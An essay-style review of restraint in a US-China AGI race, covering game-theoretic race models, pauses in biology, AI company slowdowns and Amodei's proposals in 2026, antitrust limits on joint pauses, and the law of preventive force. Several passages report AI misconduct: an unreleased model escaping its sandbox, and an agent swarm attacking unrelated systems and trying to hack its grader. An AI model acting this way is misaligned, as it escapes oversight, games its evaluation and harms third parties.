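Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, make this comparison explicit. They imagine two states developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could replace human thinking in most or all economic and military work. The state that gets there first receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If either state rushes, both pay a cost *c* for the added danger. If both are equally fast, each has a 50% chance of being first, but a cautious state with a rushing rival has a smaller chance, *x*. Rushing while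 the other is cautious therefore gains a state

(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*)

If this is more than *c*, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is less, they are in a coordination game.

For example, suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 40 and *x* is 30%. Rushing is then worth 0.2 × 60, or 12. If rushing brings a 1% chance of losing 1,000, the expected loss is 10 and each state will rush. If the chance is 2%, the expected loss is 20, and each will hold back if it trusts the other to do so. Researchers' disagreement about the probability of an AI catastrophe is therefore also a disagreement about which game the two countries are in.

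Donald Trump evidently thinks the prize is enormous. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Abraham and colleagues assume that both states see the same gains and dangers. If only one of them thought winning was worth the risk, it would rush, and the other would then do better to rush too.

In the model, one state's rushing creates the whole danger, so a state gains nothing by holding back alone. Abraham and colleagues note that this would change if two rushing states were more dangerous than one. One state's restraint would then make everyone somewhat safer, and a sufficiently worried government might hold back even without an agreement.

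An essay in Lawfare argues that racing would be against both countries' interests even if they were evenly matched. The race model supports this, since a leader takes the least care when a rival is close behind. But a narrow gap also makes cheating more tempting, because a small advantage could decide the race.

Lack of trust is the main difficulty, even for governments that fear a catastrophe. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, accepts that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained, and proposes shared warning signs and enforceable brakes to provide that confidence. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, hold that outsiders could verify and audit limits on frontier AI. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* (2026) adds that a government can't prove it is keeping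 its word unless it knows what its own companies are doing.

Restraint can also hold when states deal with each other repeatedly. Two states might both hold back on the understanding that if either cheats, both will race from then on. This threat works only if enough time remains for the punishment to hurt, and the RAND study concludes that it loses force once states believe AGI is near. Fear of a shared catastrophe would still deter some cheating, but it would not reliably deter a state that wanted above all to be first. Governments that want an agreement therefore have a strong reason to make one early, even though the danger is easier to dismiss while it still seems remote.

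Sceptics think the conditions for cooperation are missing altogether. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) argues that AI is harder to control than nuclear weapons were, because civilian and military uses are inseparable, compliance is hard to check and new developers can enter the field more easily. Its main evidence from recent events, that Russia and Ukraine rapidly built up their drone forces despite international talks, is weaker, because the two countries were at war and drones did not threaten both of them with a common catastrophe. The paper also assumes that racing always pays better for each state, which Martin and Kelly deny.

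The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026), an American think tank, objects more bluntly that China wants AI arms control because it is behind and intends to cheat, while American law would make the United States comply. *US should not view AI devt through lens of ‘hegemonic preservation’*, an opinion article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, calls for constraints on both sides but warns that Washington could use the language of arms control to make its technological lead permanent. Each article treats the other country's interest in an agreement as grounds for suspicion. If both governments reason this way, they will struggle to recognise even a sincere offer.

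*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China will reject any deal that keeps it permanently in second place. Salib wants the United States to be ready to threaten "throttling" to secure a mutual deal. Like the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol, such a threat could make refusing worse for China than agreeing. But China would have to believe that accepting the deal would end the pressure, and its government already suspects that the pressure is meant to hold it back. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) shows how badly threats could turn out. In the simplest version of its model, the two countries would grow fastest by cooperating but end up sabotaging each other. Conditions for cooperation appear possible only after Root adds risks that accumulate over time, such as misuse or loss of control.

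Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026 without agreeing to limit AI development. The Indian Express' *US and China are unlikely to limit the development of increasingly capable* attributes this to a collective action problem in which competition with rivals keeps both companies and countries from slowing down. The article describes narrow measures as more promising, such as telling each other about serious AI accidents and quickly clarifying who was behind a cyberattack. These measures would not require either country to give up its place in the race, and both would lose if one mistook an accident for an attack. Sharing accident reports might also narrow their disagreement about how dangerous the race is.

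## Voluntary moratoria and the case for stopping first

A laboratory or company that fears its own work can declare a moratorium, or temporary halt, without waiting for governments to agree, and hope that others follow. Biologists have done this several times since 1974. In 2026 the leading AI companies began to discuss slowing down together, and two of them delayed some of their own work.

### When it helps to stop alone

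An actor that stops removes one source of danger immediately. It also shows that it takes the danger seriously, and more convincingly than a speech would, because stopping requires a sacrifice. The pause may give researchers time to work on safety or governments time to write rules.

The usual objection to stopping first is that it hands the lead to less careful actors. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, used to promise not to train or release a model without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. It dropped that promise in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), arguing that if one developer paused and the others did not, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. According to Semafor, one executive explained the change by saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors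 are blazing ahead".

Whether this reply is right depends on where the danger comes from. Suppose three laboratories study dangerous viruses, and the chance of a disastrous leak over a decade is 1% at the most careful one and 2% at each of the others. The total risk is about 4.9%. If the careful laboratory stops, the risk falls to about 4.0%, even if the others carry on.

Now suppose the danger comes only from the first company to build a very powerful AI system. The chance of disaster is 5% if a careful company gets there first and 20% if a careless one does. If the careful company has an even chance of being first, the overall risk is 12.5%. If it drops out, the risk rises to 20% unless its example persuades the others to take more care. Its exit makes the world safer only if the others reduce their own risk below 12.5%.

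The reply also depends on rivals being close enough to overtake during the pause. A company with a year's lead could stop for six months and still be first. Anthropic accepts this point in its policy, where it still promises to delay a model if necessary when it has a clear lead. It makes a similar promise for when all its close competitors have strong safety measures that it has not yet matched.

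A company must also be right that it is more careful than its rivals. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Nicholas Felstead (2026), a specialist in antitrust law, points out that each laboratory might believe this about itself and conclude that it should keep going. Felstead treats this as one reason a pause should be collective.

The American decision to give up biological weapons in 1969 offers some support to both sides. A treaty banning the weapons followed in 1972, but the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its own programme. The United States could risk being wrong about Soviet intentions because it still had nuclear weapons, whereas an AI company that expects the winner to take most of the market has no such fallback.

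### Three pauses in biology

| Subject | Who called for the pause | What it covered | How long it lasted | What ended it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Eleven American scientists, led by Paul Berg | Two kinds of gene-splicing experiment | About seven months for most of the work | A conference agreed on safety rules |
| H5N1 bird flu, 2012 | About 40 influenza researchers | Experiments that could make the virus spread more easily between mammals | A year, although they had planned 60 days | The researchers declared it over after several governments had set rules |
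| Mirror life, 2024 | 38 scientists | Creating mirror bacteria | No end date | Strong evidence of safety would be needed |

By 1974 biologists could join DNA from one organism to DNA from another. Berg's group worried that bacteria carrying new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, or genes from tumour viruses, might infect people. In a letter to the journal Science, they asked colleagues around the world to hold off on such experiments, and as far as anyone knows, everyone did. They also asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the field, to set up a committee to oversee the research.

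In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most experiments could resume with precautions that matched the risk. For riskier work, these included secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside them. The most dangerous experiments stayed on hold. The NIH issued guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them as evidence of safety grew.

Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* credits Asilomar with helping to stop research from getting ahead of scientists' understanding of the risks, but warns that commercial rivals rarely hold back the way scientific rivals can. This fits the timing of the pause. Genentech, the company that did most to turn gene splicing into an industry, was founded only in 1976, so few businesses had money at stake during the pause.

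The people at Asilomar were mostly biologists, and the public had little say. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed its own halt on the riskier experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A panel of residents studied the dangers for several months and then let the work go ahead with extra safeguards. Ordinary people could evidently reach a sensible decision on a technical question in a reasonable time.

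The bird flu pause was less successful. Laboratories in Rotterdam and Wisconsin had altered the H5N1 virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza in much the same way as people. Researchers paused further experiments of this kind in January 2012, but journals published both studies during the pause. A year later, the same researchers ended the pause, although those with American funding had to wait for new government rules. People who want to resume their work may not be the best judges of when it is safe to do so, and many critics still thought these experiments too dangerous. From October 2014 to December 2017, the US government paused funding for some experiments on influenza and the SARS and MERS coronaviruses.

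Mirror life is a danger that nobody has yet created. Many of the molecules in living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like gloves. Known organisms build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars, and a mirror bacterium would reverse both. Chemists already make some mirror molecules, which could be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. The same resistance to breakdown could make a living mirror bacterium disastrous. Immune systems might fail to recognise it, and the viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it, so it might spread largely unchecked through people, animals and plants.

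In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in Science that nobody should create mirror bacteria without strong evidence that they would be safe, and asked funders not to support such work. Some of the scientists had been working towards mirror cells and dropped that goal. They thought a mirror bacterium was at least ten years away, so they gave up much less by stopping than someone with a product almost ready to sell would have. In 2025 a UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium.

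Scientists still disagree about how early to stop research that could lead to a mirror cell. A mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins, could make mirror drugs cheaply, but building one would also be a large step towards a mirror cell. The 2024 warning also did not settle who would judge any new evidence of safety.

### How AI companies came to discuss a slowdown

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful models for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but Felstead notes that no laboratory paused, and none could be confident that the others would follow if it did.

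By 2026 AI was doing a growing share of AI research. This raised the prospect of *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better successors with less and less human involvement. In June Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It thought one developer could pause alone immediately, but that this would mostly change which developer led.

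The next month, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", as Fortune (2026) reported. They asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

In August OpenAI unilaterally slowed its AI training. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that an unreleased model had escaped from its sandbox, a closed testing environment. According to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*, OpenAI was also worried by early signs that its next model, Astra, might reach the company's "critical" threshold for cyberattack ability. For two weeks OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful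 behaviour, on models it planned to release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold until it had better evidence about safety.

Not every company followed OpenAI in pausing, as the title of PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* suggests. But a month later the newsletter writer Alberto still described OpenAI and Anthropic as dominating the frontier. OpenAI evidently kept its position despite a short pause, though this is weak evidence about the effects of a year-long one.

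### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for developers to slow the rate at which they make AI more capable. Amodei's reasons were the growing speed of AI-driven research and an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. The agents also tried to hack the program grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that in six to twelve months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

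Amodei thought a slowdown had made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to study for these dangers in much depth. Current models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers have much more to study. He believed an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

In the first step of Amodei's proposal, each company would admit *embedded evaluators*, outside experts with much the same access as employees, who would check whether the company kept its safety promises and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this immediately. In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. In the third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. According to The Indian Express, Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements,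 such as a ban on AI assistance for biological weapons, before attempting a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement.

Amodei did not want American companies to slow down while Chinese ones were free to advance. He proposed tighter controls on exports of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to widen the American lead over the next three to five years, which he thought would leave more room to negotiate limits later. This protects the careful company's position, but China would have to accept falling further behind before it got a deal.

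### The replies

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed the same day that companies needed to pace frontier development. *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026) also reports that he promised to admit independent evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company SpaceXAI, replied, "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Anthropic's example persuaded its main rival to accept evaluators, which is some evidence that going first can work. However, accepting evaluators burdens a company much less than limiting its progress would.

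President Trump dismissed the idea of AI taking over the world as a "HOAX", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. The Chinese state newspaper China Daily compared the proposal to a club that had written its membership rules before announcing the guest list, and the Global Times called it an attempt to protect American dominance. The US and Chinese governments would both have to agree to the third step, but Trump saw no danger that justified slowing down, and the Chinese papers suspected that the plan would slow only China.

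Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September with leaders of six technology companies. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that it relies mainly on self-regulation.

### What changed by November

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that American law require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators. The law would also make companies wait before using a new model to improve future ones, and restrict training or use when a model's abilities exceed its safeguards. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek news report, notes that the risk assessments would cover training and use inside a company as well as public releases.

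Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, without waiting for a law. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that this allowed the company to move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues. The number doesn't measure how serious they were, but the work answers the objection that nobody would know how to use the extra time.

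Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on future ones. Amodei wanted the law to require 60 to 90 days. The Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds 14 days absurdly short. He had earlier compared the September plan to slowing from 90 to 50 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. He now thinks 85 km/h would be a fairer figure than 50.

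Häggström supposes that six more generations of models will bring AI to a dangerous level. Waiting 14 days after each would add at most 12 weeks in total. Waiting 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, which is close to the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. The real delay would be shorter, because researchers could keep using the previous model while they waited. Amodei describes the 14 days as a small first step and may extend the wait.

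Amodei still rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", because of AI's benefits, the risk that authoritarian states would get ahead, and his belief that companies can build AI safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi objects that Amodei does not explain how the company would discover it was wrong. He would also like Amodei to say whether a pause would be desirable if every relevant country and company joined it, since that would show how much of the disagreement is about rivals and how much is about the danger of AI itself.

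### Why a joint pause may be illegal

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Felstead explains that courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms. But they condemn a few kinds without considering any justification, including deals between competitors to limit output. A joint promise by AI companies to stop developing and releasing products looks very similar to such a deal. A company that pauses alone runs little antitrust risk because it has made no agreement.

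Even if a court weighed the benefits, it might not count safety among them. A professional association argued that competitive bidding would lower the quality of engineers' work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978 as an attack on the law's basic policy. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic when the danger is a catastrophe, but a company could spend years in litigation before finding out.

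The legal risk also depends on how companies arrange the pause. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed that when a model fails a test for dangerous abilities, its developer should pause and notify the others, who would then stop work on similar models until the problem was solved. The risk is low if each company decides for itself whether to pause, and much higher if they make a formal agreement. The companies could instead sign separate contracts with the same auditor, which would be easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still hold up another's product. Felstead concludes that the commitment, verification and penalties for cheating that make a pause effective also help to prove that an illegal agreement exists.

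On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They allege that the companies' leaders agreed to slow development when they publicly supported Amodei's proposal, and that this makes subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down alone, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). The public evidence of an agreement looks weak, since Musk's three-word reply set no limits. Pachocki's November proposal is much closer to what Felstead describes. Developers would commit to common limits on their models until they could understand and monitor them better, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* (do Rosario, 2026).

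Amodei had foreseen the legal problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver that would cover some conversations about safety. Altman replied that companies need not wait for an exemption before beginning. This is reasonable for measures each company can adopt separately, such as admitting evaluators, but joint limits are riskier. Felstead favours clearer guidance from the authorities or, better still, a law requiring companies to stop at specified thresholds, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. The White House Accord is not such a law. Felstead opposes a general exemption, which companies could use as cover for ordinary collusion.

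### Should companies set the pace?

The plaintiffs' lawyer, Nick Rowley, also objects to leaving AI safety to "private self-serving agreements" between powerful companies. Karpf (2026) makes a similar argument in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* Karpf accepts that Amodei is sincere but thinks that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, and that the company will revise them if they get in its way. This suspicion has some basis, because in February Anthropic had already abandoned one promise about pausing.

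Karpf also doubts that embedded evaluators would remain independent. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors have legal authority. An evaluator who earns a fifth as much as the engineers beside them may soon apply for a job at the company, while one who earns a similar salary would probably be paid by people with a stake in it. The arrangement reminds Karpf of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose fraud at its client Enron.

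Amodei answers part of this criticism in his second essay. He now wants legal requirements, and wants companies to remain liable for the harm they cause even if they obey the new rules. But a company could help write a law that suits it, and people outside the industry would still have to decide whether the proposed waiting times and tests were strict enough.

### Why restraint was easier for biologists

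In 1974 only a small community of scientists could do the experiments that worried Berg's group. They published their results, so colleagues would probably have noticed anyone who ignored the pause. Waiting seven months set their work back little, and the NIH could turn their conclusions into rules and withhold funding from laboratories that broke them. There are too few cases to tell which of these conditions mattered most, but the later pauses had problems where one was missing. The bird flu researchers decided for themselves when to resume, and the US government had to step in again less than two years later.

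Frontier AI has one of these advantages, since only a handful of companies lead the field. But they are in more than one country, and Anthropic admits that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. Waiting is also expensive. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that investors' expectations about AI support roughly 40% of the American stock market. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November, and those shareholders may lose money if it waits.

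Nobody outside the companies is responsible for deciding when an AI pause ends. OpenAI itself will decide when it has enough evidence to start its largest training run. Anthropic has said it will extend its delay if it is not satisfied with its safety work by January, but it will be judging its own progress.

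## Force and sabotage to prevent another state's catastrophe

A company that pauses can't make its rivals pause, but a state can attack the project it fears. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear research centre for this reason in 1981, and Israel and the United States have attacked Iran's nuclear sites in two campaigns since June 2025. Some analysts expect rival powers to sabotage each other's most advanced AI projects too. Force might prevent a catastrophe, but it can also kill people and start a war over a danger that didn't exist.

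### What the UN Charter allows

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against one another. The two main exceptions are force authorised by the Security Council, which any permanent member can veto, and self-defence, which Article 51 preserves "if an armed attack occurs". McMahan observes in *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent* that it may once have seemed reasonable to make a state wait until it was attacked, because war is usually disastrous and a state could often still defend itself after the attack began. A state that expects a nuclear attack may be unable to defend itself once the attack has begun.

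The usual test for using force before an attack comes from an incident in 1837, when British forces crossed into the United States and destroyed the Caroline, a steamboat that had been carrying supplies to rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later wrote that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, and leaving no choice of means and no moment for deliberation". Many governments take this to mean that a state may strike first if an attack is imminent.

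| Kind of force | What the other state has done | Usual legal view |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-defence | It has attacked | Lawful if necessary and proportionate |
| Pre-emption | It is about to attack | Disputed, but many governments accept it |
| Prevention | It might attack one day | Unlawful without the Security Council's approval |

Politicians often blur pre-emption and prevention. In its 2002 security strategy, President George W. Bush's administration claimed a right to "pre-emptive" action but sought to loosen the meaning of an imminent threat. The philosopher John Lango quotes the strategy's warning that the United States would "not hesitate to act alone, if necessary".

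Imminence may also be a stand-in for irreversibility, which matters more than time. Lee, in *Preventive Intervention After 9/11*, borrows a test from the lawyer Yoram Dinstein, who asked whether the other state had begun "an irreversible course of action" that leads to an attack. A state whose fleet has sailed to bomb a harbour has arguably done so, even if the fleet is still a week away. If the state is only building ships, it has not begun such a course and could still decide not to attack.

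The rules on self-defense deal with deliberate attacks. If a virus leaks from a foreign laboratory, or an AI system escapes its developers' control, nobody has launched an armed attack, however many people die. Article 51 therefore seems to give no right to bomb a laboratory because its staff are careless.

### Necessity and the Torrey Canyon

A state facing an accidental danger might rely on a different rule. On 18 March 1967 the Torrey Canyon, a Liberian tanker carrying about 120,000 tonnes of crude oil, ran onto a reef between Cornwall and the Isles of Scilly, outside British waters. Attempts to refloat it failed and it began to break up. Ten days after the accident, British aircraft started bombing the wreck to burn the remaining oil. Britain offered no legal justification but stressed that the danger was extreme and that everything else had failed, and no state protested.

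The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, later used the case to illustrate the plea of necessity. Under the commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a state can be excused for breaking an obligation if doing so is the only way to protect an essential interest from a "grave and imminent peril". The act must not seriously damage an essential interest of another state or of the world as a whole, and a state that helped cause the emergency can't use the plea.

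In a 1997 case about dams on the Danube, the International Court of Justice accepted that a distant peril could count as imminent if it was certain to happen. This would help a state that wanted to break a treaty to deflect an asteroid with a nuclear explosion, if astronomers were sure of the collision, but it would be of little help to a state that feared a foreign virus experiment with a 0.1% chance of disaster.

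Necessity also can't excuse aggression, because the commission's articles rule out the plea for breaches of the most basic rules of international law. The Torrey Canyon was already beyond saving, so burning it did its owners little harm, but a working laboratory has people inside and a government that may fight back. The tanker case is a better model for what governments can do after an emergency. In 1969 they agreed a convention that lets coastal states act against oil disasters on the high seas, normally after consulting the ship's home state.

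Steinhoff (2015), in *Self-Defense and Imminence*, argues that it is a mistake to use "self-defence" for both force against an imminent attacker and force against someone who merely poses a danger. The two cases are morally different, so they need different justifications with different criteria. This seems right for catastrophic accidents. A technician in a careless laboratory has not attacked anyone, so a state that killed the technician to prevent a pandemic would need a much stronger justification than one that shot down a bomber.

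### The argument for probability times harm

John Yoo, a law professor who had worked in Bush's Justice Department, argued in *Using Force* (2004) that the law of self-defence should depend less on when an attack will come and more on how likely it is and how much harm it would do. In *Optimal War and Jus Ad Bellum* (2005), Eric Posner and Alan Sykes modelled decisions to use force against "rogue" states and concluded that earlier self-defence might be proper under certain conditions.

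The first premise of the argument for preventive force is that rules about force exist to reduce harm. The second is that the expected harm from a threat depends on its probability and size, not its date, so an attack that is 50% likely next year is a bigger problem than an equally deadly one that is 5% likely tomorrow. The third is that terrorists or a hostile state could use modern weapons without first massing troops on a border, so the victim might never see an imminent attack coming. The fourth is that waiting may give the enemy time to grow stronger. It seems to follow that a state should be free to strike whenever doing so would prevent more expected harm than it causes.

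Yoo adds that lawyers largely borrowed the imminence rule from criminal law, where it makes more sense. A person who fears an attack next month can usually go to the police, but a state has no police to call.

The judge Richard Posner, Eric Posner's father, used a numerical example to analyse whether to strike preventively, and Crooked Timber's *Posner and Becker Comedy Gold* (2004) quotes it mockingly. In the example, an enemy has a 50% chance of attacking later, and the attack would cost the victim 100, so the expected loss is 50. Spending 15 on extra defences would reduce the expected loss to 20, for a total of 35. A preventive strike today would cost 5 and remove the danger. The strike is the cheapest option, and with the other figures unchanged it would be cheapest at any probability of attack above 5%.

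But the 5 includes only the striking state's own losses. If the strike also did 40 of harm to other people, the total would be 45, and the answer would depend on how much those people would suffer in the later war. The example also assumes that the strike is sure to work and that the victim knows the probability.

The first three premises seem reasonable, and the fourth is sometimes true. The conclusion is the problem, because a decision that would be right for a state with accurate information may still be a bad rule for all states to follow.

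### Why a stricter rule may save more lives

In *Preventive War*, Luban (2004) tests the proposal by imagining that every state adopted it. Henry Kissinger had warned that a general right of prevention would entitle India and Pakistan to attack each other. Luban adds North Korea and Japan, Israel and Syria, and the Soviet Union and the United States during the Cold War. In each pair, one side could at some point have believed it was better to fight now than later.

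States would also have to apply the rule in circumstances where human judgement is least reliable. Leaders can't accurately estimate the probability of an attack years away, and even the enemy's own leaders may not know what they will do. Governments acting in bad faith could exaggerate a threat, but Luban considers this a weaker objection because the other problems would remain even if everyone were honest.

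Even honest states could often be wrong. Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 suspected weapons programmes would lead to a catastrophic attack, and that intelligence agencies raise the alarm over 90% of those 20 and 10% of the 980 harmless ones. If states acted on all 18 correct alarms and 98 false ones, about five strikes in six would hit a state that was never going to attack. Someone who counted only expected harm could still accept this if each catastrophe prevented were more than about six and a half times as bad as a strike.

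That calculation leaves out how other states would respond. If Pakistan knows that India may attack whenever India privately judges the danger to be high enough, Pakistan has a reason to attack first. India can reason the same way. Luban borrows the game theorist Thomas Schelling's image of two people who each shoot in self-defence to stop the other from shooting in self-defence. Lee explains that deterrence works only if a state believes that restraint will keep it safe. Each preventive war weakens that belief and gives the next attacker a precedent and an excuse.

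Small yearly risks also add up. If a state treats an attack as imminent once its probability passes 80%, a rival with a 10% chance of attacking each year would meet that threshold after just over 15 years. By this reasoning, almost any long rivalry would eventually justify a war. Luban therefore wants evidence of the rival's intentions and past conduct, not just a cumulative probability.

Luban defends a narrow exception. A state could strike first against a "rogue state" that has a violent ideology, a record of acting on it and a growing ability to attack, as Hitler's Germany had by the mid-1930s. Only the likely victim would have this right. The exception would not cover dangers that the other state doesn't intend, since otherwise a country with large greenhouse gas emissions could become a lawful target. So even this relatively permissive view would not allow an attack on a state whose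 virus research or AI project endangered everyone by accident.

A strict rule will sometimes forbid a strike that would have saved many lives. Luban admits that nobody can run an experiment to settle which rule leads to fewer deaths. But the states that treated war as ordinary policy killed tens of millions of people in the twentieth century, and that record is better evidence than a hypothetical calculation.

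### Osirak and Iraq

Israel justified its 1981 attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor as self-defence. It argued that this was the last safe opportunity to strike, because the reactor would soon start operating and bombing it after that could spread radioactive material over Baghdad. The Security Council rejected the claim of self-defence by unanimously condemning the attack.

The strike destroyed the reactor, and Iraq never rebuilt it. But Iraq then put far more effort into a secret programme to enrich uranium, which inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. Historians disagree about how much of this Iraq would have done without the attack. The attack may have delayed an Iraqi bomb, but it probably also encouraged Iraq to work in secret.

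In *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006), the journalist Ron Suskind reported a remark that Vice President Dick Cheney made soon after the attacks of September 2001. Cheney said that if there was a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, the US government had to respond as though it were certain. Suskind argued that this thinking shaped later decisions, including the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

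The doctrine departs from expected-value reasoning by treating a 1% danger as certain, which overstates it a hundredfold. Suppose a war would kill 100,000 people and prevent an attack that would kill a million. If the attack were certain, the war would save a net 900,000 lives. If the attack had a 1% probability, the war would prevent 10,000 expected deaths and cause 100,000. A government that acted on a hundred separate 1% suspicions would also be wrong about 99 of them on average.

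American forces found no active nuclear programme and no stockpiles of biological or chemical weapons in Iraq. Luban argues that the invasion would have been unjustified even if Iraq had continued its nuclear work, because the evidence suggested that it would use nuclear weapons against Iran or perhaps Israel, not the United States. Clear evidence that Saddam Hussein was seeking a nuclear weapon to give to terrorists would have changed that conclusion, but a worry that some future Iraqi leader might do so would not.

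*The Future of Preemption* (The American Interest, 2005) argued that failure in Iraq had all but ruled out another war like it, and that even Americans would find it nearly impossible to agree on one.

### The strikes on Iran

In June 2025 Israel, joined by the United States, bombed Iranian nuclear sites during a 12-day campaign. The two countries began a larger war on 28 February 2026, and the first strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The heaviest fighting ended in April. President Trump has long said the purpose was to stop Iran from building a nuclear weapon, which Iran denies trying to do.

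*Three independent justifications for the U.S./Israeli operations against Iran* (2026), a post on Duke University's Lawfire blog, argues that the 2026 attack was lawful. Its first argument is that the United States and Iran were already at war. Iran and the militias it armed had attacked Americans for years, and on this view a state that is already defending itself does not need to show a new imminent threat before each strike.

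The second argument is that imminence now means the last feasible opportunity to act. In 2025 Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, which it could have enriched within days to the 90% needed for an effective bomb. Its air defences were weak after the June strikes, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that in a year or 18 months Iran would have too many missiles and drones for anyone to stop it. The third argument is humanitarian and rests on the Iranian government's killing of thousands of protesters in January. The post admits that states have not accepted a clear legal right to intervene on these grounds without the Security Council's approval.

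UN secretary-general António Guterres said that the airstrikes violated the Charter. *The Limits of Coercion* (2026), an article by scholars at the Australian National University and Shiraz University, examines the June 2025 campaign. It draws on decisions of the International Court of Justice to argue that the ability to build a nuclear weapon is not grave enough to count as an armed attack, and so does not trigger the right of self-defence.

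The argument from an existing war is worrying because it could exempt any long and violent rivalry from the imminence test. After June 2025, Iran could have made a similar argument for attacking Israel. The last-opportunity argument is stronger, since a state that must always wait until a missile is on the launch pad may be unable to defend itself. But the argument also makes the target's weakness a reason to attack, so a strong state could use it against a weaker rival whenever that rival tried to rebuild its defences.

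The effects of the strikes are only partly known. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the 2025 campaign destroyed or badly damaged Iran's enrichment plants, apart from one at Isfahan that Iran had declared but never let inspectors see. Asharq Al-Awsat, an Arabic newspaper, reports that Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), has said there is no sign that Iran has tried to rebuild the damaged sites.

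Before June 2025 the agency's inspectors visited Iranian sites almost every day. By November 2026, however, they had lost track of the 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium and of about 8,600 kg of less enriched material, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. The only site they had recently been able to visit was the Bushehr power plant, in September. That month the agency's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, as Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports.

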